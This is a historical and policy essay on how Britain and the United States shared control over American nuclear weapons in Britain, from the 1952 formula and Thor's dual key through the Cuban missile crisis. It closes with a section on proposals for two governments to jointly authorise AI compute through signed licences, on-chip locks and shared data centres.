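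Nitze's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* records the American answers. H. Freeman Matthews of the State Department said the United States would obviously need British agreement before using the bases for military operations. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the United States did not intend to use anybody's territory without consent, "certainly in the initial stages of a war".

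The Americans were much firmer on the second question. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, said he might accept regular talks on three conditions:

1. The United States would accept no limit on its sovereignty over general war or the use of atomic weapons.
2. The talks would be an exchange of views, without commitment.
3. The United States would not even commit itself to talk, and would only state its present intention to do so.

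Franks said that an expression of intent was in a sense a commitment. Nitze disagreed, saying that an honest statement of what a government now intended to do placed no obligation on it later. When Air Marshal Sir William Elliot suggested exchanging papers, Matthews preferred not to, because he thought print tended to make views rigid.

Truman and Churchill, who had replaced Attlee, published the joint-decision formula, including its phrase about circumstances, on 9 January 1952. In the text held by the Truman Library (1952), they "reaffirm" it as an existing understanding. British ministers could now tell Parliament that Britain controlled its own bases, as Franks had said the Prime Minister needed to. The Americans apparently took the words to mean less. The National Security Archive's summary of American records describes the formula as calling for consultation if time permitted. A joint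 decision requires both governments' consent even when time is short, so the two readings would have differed most in a sudden attack.

Both governments understood that the formula applied only to bases in Britain. When Churchill heard a rumour in June 1952 that the Americans might use atomic weapons to destroy dams on the Yalu River, between China and Korea, he had to write urgently to Truman to ask about it. There was no such plan. The formula did not restrict preparations either. In December 1957 George Brown asked which part of it covered putting American bombers in Britain on 15-minute alert. Harold Macmillan replied that it dealt with the use of the bases and was "not concerned with the state of readiness" (Hansard, 1957).

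After the American government changed in January 1953, the British had to ask for assurances again. In March Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, asked John Foster Dulles for a public reaffirmation of the 1952 formula and a private assurance from President Dwight Eisenhower like the one Truman had given. Dulles agreed to the first on the spot, changing "reaffirm" to "confirm", and the State Department's Office of the Historian has published the resulting communiqué. The second request went badly. According to the National Security Archive's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953), Dulles's adviser on atomic energy said that Truman's private assurances had never bound the American government. Eden agreed, but he wanted only a personal promise to consult and stressed that Britain did not mean it to be a veto.

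Eisenhower would not repeat Truman's assurance, but he told Eden that in an emergency the United States would take "every possible step" to consult Britain and other allies. Dulles had warned him that a stronger promise would encourage other NATO countries to seek a veto. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a "prolonged and uneasy dialogue" over these years, in which Britain pressed for a formal agreement on consultation and the Americans were determined to keep the decision for themselves.

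### Submarines at Holy Loch

A rule about bases did not suit submarines, which leave their base and fire from the sea. In late 1959 American officers approached Britain about facilities in Scotland for submarines carrying Polaris, a nuclear missile launched underwater. According to Macmillan's account in Hansard (1960), he discussed the idea with Eisenhower at Camp David in March 1960, and the two governments settled the main principles at the end of October. The base would be at Holy Loch, on the Clyde.

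Macmillan raised the possibility of a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of Britain, but Eisenhower thought this impractical. He promised that no missile would be launched from British territorial waters without British consent. For launches elsewhere, he offered only the assurance he had given Eden. A submarine commander would have had little reason to fire from British waters, so the firm promise covered the least likely case. In a Commons debate that December, a member said he had heard that nine submarines would use the loch and that three would always be there (Hansard 1960). If he was right, the other six could be at sea.

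Macmillan wanted to publish the terms, but the Pentagon objected, so he had to rely on what he called a "gentleman's agreement". This caused trouble almost at once, when he announced the base on 1 November and said that there would be the fullest possible consultation before anyone fired the missiles. American officials contradicted him. Lord Home, the Foreign Secretary, then told the House of Lords that consultation could not necessarily be guaranteed in an emergency, so the agreement differed from the one on bombers. The Press' *Transatlantic Row Over Polaris Base* (1960), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes the quarrel.

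Members of Parliament worked out much of the difference without seeing the terms. One member, Rankin, asked whether Britain now had an agreement covering only the bases, and a mere understanding between two leaders covering the submarines and missiles (Hansard, 1960). He wanted Macmillan to make sure that the next President interpreted the understanding the same way. On 13 December another member, Manuel, suggested that Macmillan was in difficulty because he had no "safeguarding agreement" on Polaris. Macmillan replied that he could be led into a long discussion but thought he had done very well that day (Hansard, 1960). The secrecy put Britain at a disadvantage, because breaking a secret promise would have embarrassed a President less than breaking a published one.

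Macmillan had his own reasons for disliking firm commitments. A week earlier he had told the Commons that consultation was desirable, but that "the absolute certainty of retaliation" deterred aggression. For that reason, he said, Britain had given no specific undertakings, apparently meaning undertakings to consult others about using nuclear weapons. In the same exchange, the Liberal leader, Jo Grimond, said it was curious that Britain continually demanded specific undertakings from the Americans (Hansard, 1960).

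A British key would have been hard to add to this arrangement because somebody would have had to carry it on every patrol. It would also have given Britain a veto over American submarines far from British territory, and Eisenhower had already refused a much smaller concession.

### The cruise missile dispute

In 1983, twenty years after Thor left service, David Owen and other critics cited it as a political precedent. They asked why Britain should accept less control over the American cruise missiles than it had over Thor. The cruise missiles were part of a NATO deployment, and American crews would operate them.

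The government based its answer on ownership. Britain had owned and manned Thor, as Lord Belstead pointed out, but the cruise missiles belonged to the United States. Britain could have had a dual key on the same terms as for Thor only by buying the missiles and their equipment, and ministers did not think the extra control was worth the money. They held that the understanding of 1952 already gave Britain the right to refuse.

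The critics could answer that this understanding had always included the phrase about circumstances, and that American records described it as less than a right of consent. A British key would have let Britain prevent a launch however either government interpreted the words. Owen's inquiry into the faults in Thor's locks did little to help his case, because it showed that a key might not work as its owner expected, although those faults had weakened only the American veto and the British one still worked.

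If Britain had bought the missiles, they would also have had British crews, and at the Thor sites the crews had protected the British veto better than the lock did. A British officer with a key but no British crew would have been almost as isolated as the American at a Thor site, though British forces outside the base could have helped him.

The government kept its position. In 1986, when asked about American weapons based in Britain, the defence minister John Stanley quoted the 1952 communiqué (Hansard, 1986). The cruise missiles left Britain in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to abolish weapons of that class.

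### American bombs for British F-35As

In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35As, American-designed fighters that can carry nuclear bombs, and join NATO's nuclear mission. In that mission, allied air forces supply the aircraft and crews, while the United States keeps custody of the bombs. The government chose to base the fighters at Marham, where RAF Valiants had carried American bombs under NATO command until 1965.

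This division of labour is closer to Thor than to the cruise missiles. The United States could withhold the bombs, and Britain could keep its aircraft on the ground. Britain would have a veto without a separate key, because an American officer could not fly the mission without an RAF pilot.

The decision reversed a long withdrawal. Gower wrote in 2019 that American bombs had left Britain in 2006 and that shorter-range nuclear weapons were "extremely unlikely to return" to the British armed forces. He also described consultation links, no longer needed by Britain, that had once connected the two countries at every level from the Prime Minister to the units involved. If British aircraft are to carry American bombs again, the two governments will presumably have to rebuild some of those links.

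### What the key added

The table shows what Britain could have withheld in each case if the United States had wanted to use a weapon and Britain had not.

| American weapon | Who owned and operated the carrier | What Britain could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on American bombers in Britain | United States | Permission to use the base |
| Thor warheads | Britain | Its key, its crews and the missile |
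| Polaris missiles at Holy Loch | United States | Permission to use the base or to fire from British waters |
| Cruise missiles | United States | Permission to use the base |
| Bombs for the F-35A, as planned | Britain | The aircraft and the pilot |

If Britain had refused consent, the President could still have sent American bombers from the bases unless British forces physically obstructed them. The British key to Thor let Britain physically enforce its right of consent, but only for those missiles.

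The key also prevented the United States from acting first and explaining afterwards that there had been no time to talk, as it could under a promise to consult. An American President who wanted to launch a Thor had to ask, because the missile could not be launched until a British officer turned his key. Churchill, by contrast, had heard about the supposed attack on the Yalu dams through rumour.

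Promises between leaders also needed renewing when the President changed, whereas a key works the same way under any President for as long as the weapon stays in service. A month before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, a senior British diplomat was asking how to get him to reaffirm Eisenhower's assurances. Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, but Harold Wilson did not write to him about the understanding until August, and Nixon confirmed it in September. For about eight months, Britain relied on a former President's word.

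### Why a promise might have been enough

There is a good case that Britain did not need keys. In 1951 Matthews and Bradley refused almost every commitment the British asked for, yet in private they took it for granted that the United States could not use British bases without British agreement. They evidently thought this followed from British sovereignty and did not depend on a treaty. The United States also wanted to keep its bases. A President who launched from Britain against the Prime Minister's wishes would have put them at risk, both in Britain and in other countries whose governments would have noticed.

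The two governments could also extend the promise to new weapons. When the Americans planned to store nuclear depth bombs in Britain for the Dutch navy, Wilson asked in 1965 that their release require a joint decision, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. Later amendments covered American depth bombs in Bermuda and the missile that replaced Polaris. As far as the National Security Archive could establish, Presidents always accepted Britain's proposed revisions. Negotiating a key for each new weapon would have been slower, and for the submarines it would probably have been impossible.

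At the 1951 meeting, Franks agreed that the basic problem was much wider than the bases. He called the problem of British control over them "essentially illusory", presumably because the Americans had just accepted that they needed British agreement to use the bases. The harder question was whether there would be a war at all. If the United States went to war with the Soviet Union, it could launch from elsewhere and Britain would probably be attacked anyway, so a veto over the weapons in Britain would not have kept the country out of the war. Influence over the American decision to fight might have done so, but it depended on trust and regular talks, which a dispute over keys could have damaged.

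These arguments are strongest for a slow crisis, when a President has time to consult and still expects to need his allies afterwards. They are weaker for a sudden attack, because a President who believed that missiles were on their way might have cared little about the future of the bases, and the Americans had consistently refused to give Britain a veto in that case. The long record of renewals is weak evidence here, because no President ever tried to launch a nuclear strike from Britain over a Prime Minister's objection.

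## What the veto left uncovered in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the RAF made almost every Thor in Britain ready to launch, apparently without consulting the Americans. In the same week the United States prepared for an attack on Cuba, and British officials expected it to tell them beforehand but not to ask them. Neither act needed a key, so the dual-key system gave neither government a way to stop the other.

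An American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October. Kennedy learned of them two days later, and on 21 October he told the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore. The next evening he announced a naval blockade of the island on television. He then telephoned Macmillan, at 12.30 a.m. London time, and said he had just finished his speech, according to The National Archives' *Kennedy & Macmillan talk about Cuba*. Later that morning Macmillan told the Cabinet that Kennedy regretted the lack of consultation but had thought speed essential. The minutes are extracted in Woolven's *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*.

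### The alert of 27 October

Macmillan worried that military preparations could help to cause a war. Over dinner on 22 October he warned General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, about the mobilisations of August 1914. At 11 a.m. on Saturday 27 October he met Sir Thomas Pike, the Chief of the Air Staff, and told him that he wanted no overt preparations and did not want Bomber Command alerted, but did want it ready to take "the appropriate steps" if necessary.

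Pike told Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, to be on alert and keep his key personnel on their stations. At 1 p.m. Cross's headquarters ordered Alert Condition 3, a precautionary alert that lasted until 5 November. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1962* dates the alert from 26 October to 2 November, but one Bomber Command group's records from the time support the later dates.

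Cross told his commanders in November that the force had made 59 of its 60 Thors serviceable "simply by use of the telephone", with no visible change. If 39 missiles were normally ready, the alert added 20. But Cross wrote on 30 November that 54 Thors were normally 15 minutes from launch, which would mean the alert added only five.

By then the American authentication officers were wearing their keys around their necks. In a paper in *Seeing Off the Bear* (Miller, 1995), the proceedings of an Anglo-American air force conference, Stephen Twigge reported that these officers were highly agitated and constantly on the telephone, while the RAF men were "very laid back". He also reported that the missiles had apparently stood upright for about three days, and that those at Hemswell might even have been fuelled. He took these details from correspondents' letters, and he and Scott call the evidence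 contested in their later article. A crew had to roll back the shelter to raise a missile, so the report of upright missiles is hard to reconcile with Cross's remark that nothing visible changed.

An alert could be dangerous even if nobody meant to fire. On 26 October the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told Ormsby-Gore that a very serious situation would arise if the Soviet Union moved any of its missiles in Cuba into a firing position. The Americans were treating Soviet readiness as a sign of Soviet intentions. If Soviet leaders had judged Thor the same way, they might have taken Cross's alert for preparation to attack. They do not seem to have done so, and Twigge and Scott found no Soviet attempt to link Thor to the missiles in Cuba. Still, the alert could have increased the danger to both countries, and the American key could not prevent it because the 1958 agreement required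 a joint decision only for a launch.

### What Washington knew

Cross readied the missiles on his own initiative, according to Ian Madelin, the head of the RAF's Air Historical Branch, who discussed the crisis with him in 1993. Cross could not have hidden this from the Americans in Britain, because the dual key meant that SAC's 7th Air Division had to know. He knew that the division was reporting back to SAC.

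Cross often chatted by telephone with SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, but during the crisis he had no direct contact with SAC and "there was no one on the end of the phone". He suspected that this was deliberate. Madelin, whose remarks are also in the volume edited by Miller, thought cutting off contact would have made sense if the Americans wanted to conduct the confrontation alone.

It is unclear who outside SAC knew of the higher British alert. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist who studied accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons, found no indication in the available records that senior political or military authorities in Washington knew. According to Twigge and Scott, Kennedy was told the alert state of the Jupiter missiles and of seven RAF aircraft assigned to NATO, but not of the Thors. Somebody may have told him without leaving a record. But he may not have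 known that the Thors were being made ready, even though the United States had an officer with a key at every Thor site.

The Americans had similar freedom with their own forces in Britain. Their F-100 fighter-bombers, which carried nuclear bombs, appear to have gone on a covert alert several hours before Kennedy's speech. The joint-decision formula for the bases did not cover readiness either, as Macmillan had told the Commons in 1957.

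At RAF Marham, the alert seems to have weakened American control. The Valiant bombers there carried American bombs, and during the crisis the base was ordered to load every available aircraft. Twigge was told that the American custodians had too few men to guard all the bombs outside the usual compounds, so their commander handed control to the RAF base commander. If so, Bomber Command had effective control of 24 Valiants with two bombs each. Twigge's evidence is again private correspondence, and he allows that an American airman standing near the aircraft may still have counted as custody.

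### The dispute over Cross's authority

Sagan criticised Cross for the alert. He cited Lord Zuckerman, then the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, who recalled that nobody in the ministry had ordered Cross to change Bomber Command's alert state. Sagan tentatively concluded that senior civilians, including the Prime Minister, "were not fully cognizant" of what was happening. He thought the case showed how a commander's interest in readiness can conflict with civilian authorities' interest in safety.

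A memoir by Stewart Menaul, Cross's senior staff officer, gives some support to this view. Menaul wrote that Cross raised the force's readiness at about 2 a.m. on the Saturday as part of a training exercise, and that probably no more than a handful of people outside Bomber Command knew about it. On that account, Cross acted nine hours before Macmillan met Pike.

The official records contradict Menaul on the timing, placing the alert two hours after Macmillan's meeting with Pike. Alert Condition 3 was also designed so that the head of Bomber Command could order it without asking ministers. A Bomber Command order of 2 November, which Woolven reproduces, describes it as allowing him to take "certain precautionary measures" during political tension. On 31 October Cross wrote that he had been prepared to bring 75 per cent of his aircraft to readiness, but could not give the order for fear of upsetting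 the negotiations between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Twigge and Scott conclude there is no evidence that Cross exceeded his authority.

They are probably right about his authority, but Sagan may have been right that ministers did not know everything. At 2.30 p.m. on the Saturday, the Chiefs of Staff agreed that for the moment no action was needed beyond alerting key personnel. Making nearly all the Thors ready arguably went further. On the Sunday, after Khrushchev had announced that he would withdraw his missiles, the Minister of Defence saw no immediate need for precautions. That afternoon, Bomber Command ordered one of its groups to double the number of bombers it kept on quick alert, starting the next morning.

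Ministers seem to have given the RAF a good deal of freedom. Sir Michael Quinlan, then Pike's private secretary, remembered the political guidance as "Nothing overt, please", with the military left largely to get on with it. Madelin says that when Pike and the Secretary of State for Air met Cross at a London club, apparently on that Sunday, they asked him, "Well, what shall we do?", and he persuaded them to do nothing more. The government had limited the RAF's visible actions but had not said how many missiles could be ready.

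### Information rather than consultation

On the evening of 26 October Kennedy told Macmillan by telephone that if work on the Cuban sites continued for another 48 hours, he would face "some hard decisions". He promised to call before doing "anything of a drastic nature", according to the transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's telephone call with British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan*. The next day Pike told the other Chiefs of Staff that Kennedy would destroy the sites unless he received adequate assurances within 48 hours, although Kennedy had not committed himself to that.

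The procedures for a joint decision on Thor did not apply to an American attack on Cuba with American forces. The British Chiefs expected the Americans to notify Britain before they acted, but noted that "this might take the form of information rather than consultation". Rusk had promised to consult Britain, France and West Germany before any decision. Sir Harold Caccia at the Foreign Office did not rely on that promise, and thought a call from Kennedy would be only a formality. He had reason to be pessimistic, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington favoured a surprise attack and proposed to notify Macmillan at least two hours beforehand.

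Caccia warned in a brief for the Foreign Secretary on 27 October that a request for more time would look like wanting to "chicken out". He did not rule out a British initiative, but thought it had to come within 24 hours and must not interfere with what the Americans were already trying.

A Prime Minister asked to release the British key would have faced a harder version of this problem, because refusing would have damaged the alliance far more than asking for a summit would have, and agreeing would have meant taking part in a nuclear attack.

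An American attack on Cuba would also have moved British forces closer to war. The Chiefs of Staff wanted Bomber Command alerted and dispersed if there were positive signs of an imminent American attack, because they thought the deterrent would not be credible otherwise. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Home, later told the Cabinet that the Soviet government would almost certainly have responded in Berlin, creating a real risk of nuclear war. The United States might not have asked Britain for its key until days after making the decision that led to the war.

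### Macmillan's offer to immobilise the Thors

Macmillan tried to use Thor in the crisis mainly by offering to immobilise it. On 26 October the Foreign Office asked Ormsby-Gore whether it might help if Britain accepted United Nations observers at the Thor sites, since this might make it easier for Turkey, which had American Jupiters, to accept similar treatment. That evening Macmillan asked Kennedy whether Britain should offer to immobilise its Thors during a conference, to help the Russians "save face".

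Kennedy replied, "let me put that into the machinery". He did not want "too many dismantlings", because the Russians might then also ask about the missiles in Turkey and Italy. Macmillan saw no reason for them to ask, since Britain had 60 missiles, more than there were in Cuba.

The next day Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Macmillan drafted a message to him and sent it to Kennedy first. It proposed a standstill with these terms:

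1. The Soviet Union would stop work on the Cuban sites, send no more ballistic missiles and make the existing ones inoperable, under United Nations authority.
2. The United States would lift the blockade and take no military action against Cuba.
3. Britain would immobilise its Thors under similar arrangements for as long as the standstill lasted.

British experts suggested taking the missiles off their launchers and storing them separately under cover, so that inspectors would need to check only the launchers. They thought this would make little difference to the Soviet side, because its missiles normally took four to eight hours to prepare. It would presumably have made more difference to Britain, since Cross was getting 59 Thors to within 15 minutes of launch that same weekend.

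Ormsby-Gore reported that Kennedy was "not happy" with the proposal. At 4 a.m. on Sunday in London, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Macmillan's private secretary that the time for it was "not yet right". He described the Thors as a card that they might play differently if the crisis got much worse. Some of Macmillan's colleagues also had doubts, because the offer might look like appeasement. Sir Patrick Dean, by then Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, had permission to raise the idea with its acting Secretary-General but didn't. Later that Sunday, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, and Macmillan never sent him the message.

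Decades later, Twigge and Scott asked two of Kennedy's advisers about his response. Robert McNamara, his Defense Secretary, thought it was a polite refusal. Bundy guessed that Kennedy did not want any British action until he needed it. During the crisis, Kennedy had secretly promised Khrushchev that he would withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey, and there is no evidence that the British found out.

Britain could physically have immobilised the Thor missiles without American help, because it owned them and employed the crews. The joint-decision clause did not require Britain to keep them ready. But Macmillan wanted his offer to immobilise the missiles to support Kennedy's diplomacy, and making it against Kennedy's wishes could have divided the allies in public, so he dropped the offer.

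### Sixty missiles out of 5,000 warheads

Twigge and Scott estimate that the United States had about 5,000 nuclear warheads able to strike the Soviet Union. Britain could have removed 60 of them, or 1.2 per cent, by withholding its key at every site. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts only the weapons that a large American attack would have used, and estimates just over 3,500, with a combined power of about 6,300 megatons. He also gives figures for the long-range missiles in American silos and submarines, and for the Thors and Jupiters in Europe.

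| What is counted | American total | Thor's part | Thor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads able to strike the Soviet Union | About 5,000 | 60 | 1.2% |
| Weapons in a large American attack | About 3,500 | 60 | 1.7% |
| Explosive power of that attack | About 6,300 megatons | 86 megatons | 1.4% |
| Ballistic missiles, at the peak of the alert | 399 | 60 | 15% |

The last row is a reason not to dismiss Thor altogether, because a Thor could hit its target soon after launch, while most American warheads were on bombers that took hours to arrive from the United States. But withholding the British key would have spared few targets, if any, because other weapons could have struck many of the same places. When the two air forces began coordinating their plans in the late 1950s, they found that SAC already covered every Bomber Command target. By 1962 they had paired some Thors with American F-100s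 based in Britain. The aircraft would bomb first and a Thor would follow within a minute, so that the target would probably be destroyed even if one of the launch sites was lost.

Britain also could not veto launches from the American submarines based at Holy Loch once they had left British waters. The commander of one submarine recalled that two others under repair at the loch put to sea within 24 hours of the alert level rising. Norris counts seven American missile submarines on alert during the crisis, with 112 missiles between them, nearly twice the number of Thors.

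Withholding the key would not have kept Britain out of a nuclear war either. The Soviet Union had more than 550 medium- and intermediate-range missiles, many of them probably aimed at Europe. In Britain they could have struck the V-bomber bases, the American airfields and Holy Loch. A Soviet commander would have had good military reasons to attack these places even if every Thor had stayed on its launcher, and he might not have known that the British had refused to fire.

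### What the veto was still worth to Britain

The British veto may have mattered even though Thor was only about 1 per cent of the American force. A country may reasonably care more about weapons its own servicemen fire from its own soil than about the same number fired from elsewhere. The British government would have been responsible for the deaths those missiles caused. It also had a special interest in preventing a launch by mistake, since the Soviet Union would probably have retaliated against the country the missile came from, however small Thor's share of the American force.

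This is a good argument for the veto in a small or accidental war. If weapons had been about to be fired only from Britain, withholding the key could have prevented the whole exchange. Thor would also have mattered more in a war confined to Europe and the western Soviet Union. Norris estimates that the United States had about 500 weapons in that region able to strike Soviet territory, so the 60 Thors would have been 12 per cent of them. But he thinks such a limited war was unlikely, because American war plans included these weapons in the global attack.

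The argument is much weaker for the war that threatened in October 1962, which would probably have begun with an American attack on Cuba and spread through Berlin. In February 1963 William Warbey, a Labour member, asked Macmillan whether the precautions taken during the crisis were meant to prepare the missiles and bombers for attack, or to immobilise them so that Britain would have "been able to stay out" of a nuclear war (Hansard (1963)). Macmillan would not add to his statement that the precautions had been normal.

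A British government could have attempted Warbey's second possibility, but locking up its keys would have been only a small part of it. Britain would also have had to ground its own bombers, stop the Americans from using their bases, and convince the Soviet government, perhaps within hours, that it had done both. It would have been abandoning its NATO allies, including West Germany, when they were most at risk.

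In the same exchange the Liberal leader, Jo Grimond, asked whether allies should consult about the diplomatic and defence decisions that lead to a crisis, as well as about the crisis itself. For Britain in 1962, a say in Kennedy's decision whether to attack Cuba would have mattered more than the power to veto the launch of 60 Thor missiles afterwards.

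## How two governments could jointly authorise AI compute

The British key covered 60 missiles out of thousands of American nuclear weapons. A joint lock on AI compute could cover a much larger share of what it was meant to control, because developers of the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the usual reasons for governing AI through its chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and send abroad, but chips are physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, usually in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. A government can therefore find the chips, measure how much computing they do and keep them from people it does not trust. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation,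 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply of AI chips with the nuclear trade. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

A few countries also hold most of the finished chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Other governments might fear that an early lead would keep growing, because AI can help to build better AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a race for that lead could weaken nuclear deterrence and tempt rivals into dangerous steps to stop the leader. It considers a mutual veto as one remedy. Each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI compute, or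 could block only new kinds of training run. The veto would be meant to let the weaker side bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology, and the states would not be expected to use it often.

### The 2024 proposal and its successors

Sastry and colleagues called their version multiparty control. Chips would begin a large training run only after each of several parties had cryptographically signed the workload. Each party signs with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

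They described the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They cited the permissive action link as a precedent, but the comparison is loose because one government controls the code, whereas multiparty control could give several governments a signature each.

Since then, most of the detailed work has been on the lock itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposed a system called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything going in and out and could stop the AI chip from working. Governments could set it to require several states' approval for a large training run. Later that year, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands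 of small locks, called security blocks, into the AI chip itself.

### From request to expiry

Petrie designed his blocks for an unspecified authoriser and mentioned approval by several parties as a later extension. With two governments as authorisers, the cycle would run as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to both governments.
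2. Each government decides whether to approve. If it does, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks both signatures against public keys built into its circuits. It also checks that the licence matches its current nonce, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
4. A valid licence adds a set amount to the allowance, and every operation the block permits subtracts one.
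5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls until a new licence arrives.

A government refuses by not signing. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has hidden and disconnected from the internet.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about half of one per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The attacker could not rely on chance either, because even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce would match an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

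The allowance counts operations, not days, so a chip left switched on but idle would apparently keep it. A government that changed its mind after signing would have to wait for the owner to use up the allowance. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents already in use, has licences that specify a model, a computing budget and a period of validity. Such a time limit would deal with idle chips if the chip had a clock that its owner could not turn back.

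Petrie's basic block has no information about the job it permits, so with a valid licence it would allow a dangerous training run as well as medical research.

### Approving a job, a chip or a building

If the governments approved each job separately, they would know what they were agreeing to, but the chip would have to identify the approved job and block everything else. Petrie leaves this to future work. A guarantee processor could do some of it by checking, for example, how much computing had gone into a model. It could not determine a user's intentions because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer might also train several smaller models that each stay under a compute limit and then combine them into one system.

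Expiring licences are simpler because they permit general use of the chip for a set period, but it is difficult to choose how long that period should be. Petrie suggests licences that last days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection. FlexHEG's rules might need renewing every three months. Frontier models take months to train, so if a government signed a three-month licence and changed its mind the next day, much of a training run could be finished before the licence expired. Daily licences would let the government stop the run sooner, but a diplomatic quarrel or a damaged cable could also stop it if either prevented renewal.

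*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for chips that keep running at reduced capacity after their licence expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest falling back on a basic set of rules that would always permit small clusters and certain models already approved as safe.

Two governments could also staff a data centre together, which would need no new chip. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward method of governance. Officers from both countries could control the doors, the power supply and the computers that start each job. The officers would still have trouble telling what a job was for, and the host government would control everything outside the site.

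| Arrangement | What the lock covers | Who holds the hardware | Who holds the signing keys | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval per job, using guarantee processors | A particular training run or model | The chip's owner | Each government has one | The manufacturer for hardware; both governments must sign changes to the built-in software |
| Expiring licences, using Petrie's blocks | All use beyond the current allowance | The chip's owner | Each government has one | The manufacturer, by replacing the chip, because the keys and circuits are permanent |
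| Joint staffing | The building, its power and its controls | The host country, with both governments' staff inside | Nobody needs one; staff hold passes and passwords | Technicians from both countries, with parts from the manufacturer |

*Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the real governing authority. When two governments hold keys, control depends equally on the rule for combining them. If the chip needs both signatures, either government can stop it by refusing to sign. If either signature is enough, the chip stops only when both refuse, so neither government has a veto. The second rule would protect a country that feared being cut off by the other.

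### How ready the technology is

No AI chip now on sale is known to require two governments' signatures to run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. He rated on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations, as needing research and development, his category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. An expiring licence like Petrie's depends on such a count.

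Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If they had started when he published in April 2026, the chips would have become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Companies would still own older chips without locks. The scheme is possible only because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the development work.

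Other options are quicker. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were built for debugging and can be reached through its firmware, the chip's built-in software. Ansari considers these counters the weakest choice against a determined adversary. Petrie earlier proposed an off-switch that used existing security hardware. He regards it as faster to deploy but more open to physical attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes to software and firmware as well as hardware, including additions to chips that companies already own.

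Supporters of these schemes also acknowledge that much is unfinished. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose making licences part of a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". They say some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

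Ansari argues that the right standard for the hardware is evidence of tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, because no hardware will resist a state forever. Such evidence may be enough for two governments if each can inspect the chips and respond when it finds a broken seal, but it is less reassuring if a few weeks of unauthorised computing could do serious harm.

### Chips that already cross borders

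American export controls are probably the closest thing to a lock now in operation. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. An export licence determines who may receive the chips, but Ansari notes that the controls provide no way to verify how buyers use the chips. The controls also do not reliably prevent diversion. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US government can refuse future shipments, but an ordinary export licence does not let it switch off chips already exported.

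Data centres that American companies run abroad come a little closer to joint control. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud facilities in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips that AI uses. The American government could presumably stop work at such a data centre by ordering the company to cut off its customers, and the host government could do so by ordering the building to close. But export controls and foreign hosting do not by themselves require the company to get both governments' approval before it starts a job, though particular contracts may impose stricter terms.

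Jointly owned AI projects could go further, but so far they are mostly proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international laboratory, modelled on the European physics organisation CERN, that could halt its work if a member raised serious safety concerns. Belfield proposes that the United States lead a partnership with its allies. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues want middle-sized powers to build frontier models together, partly because they fear that the United States or China could cut off access to theirs.

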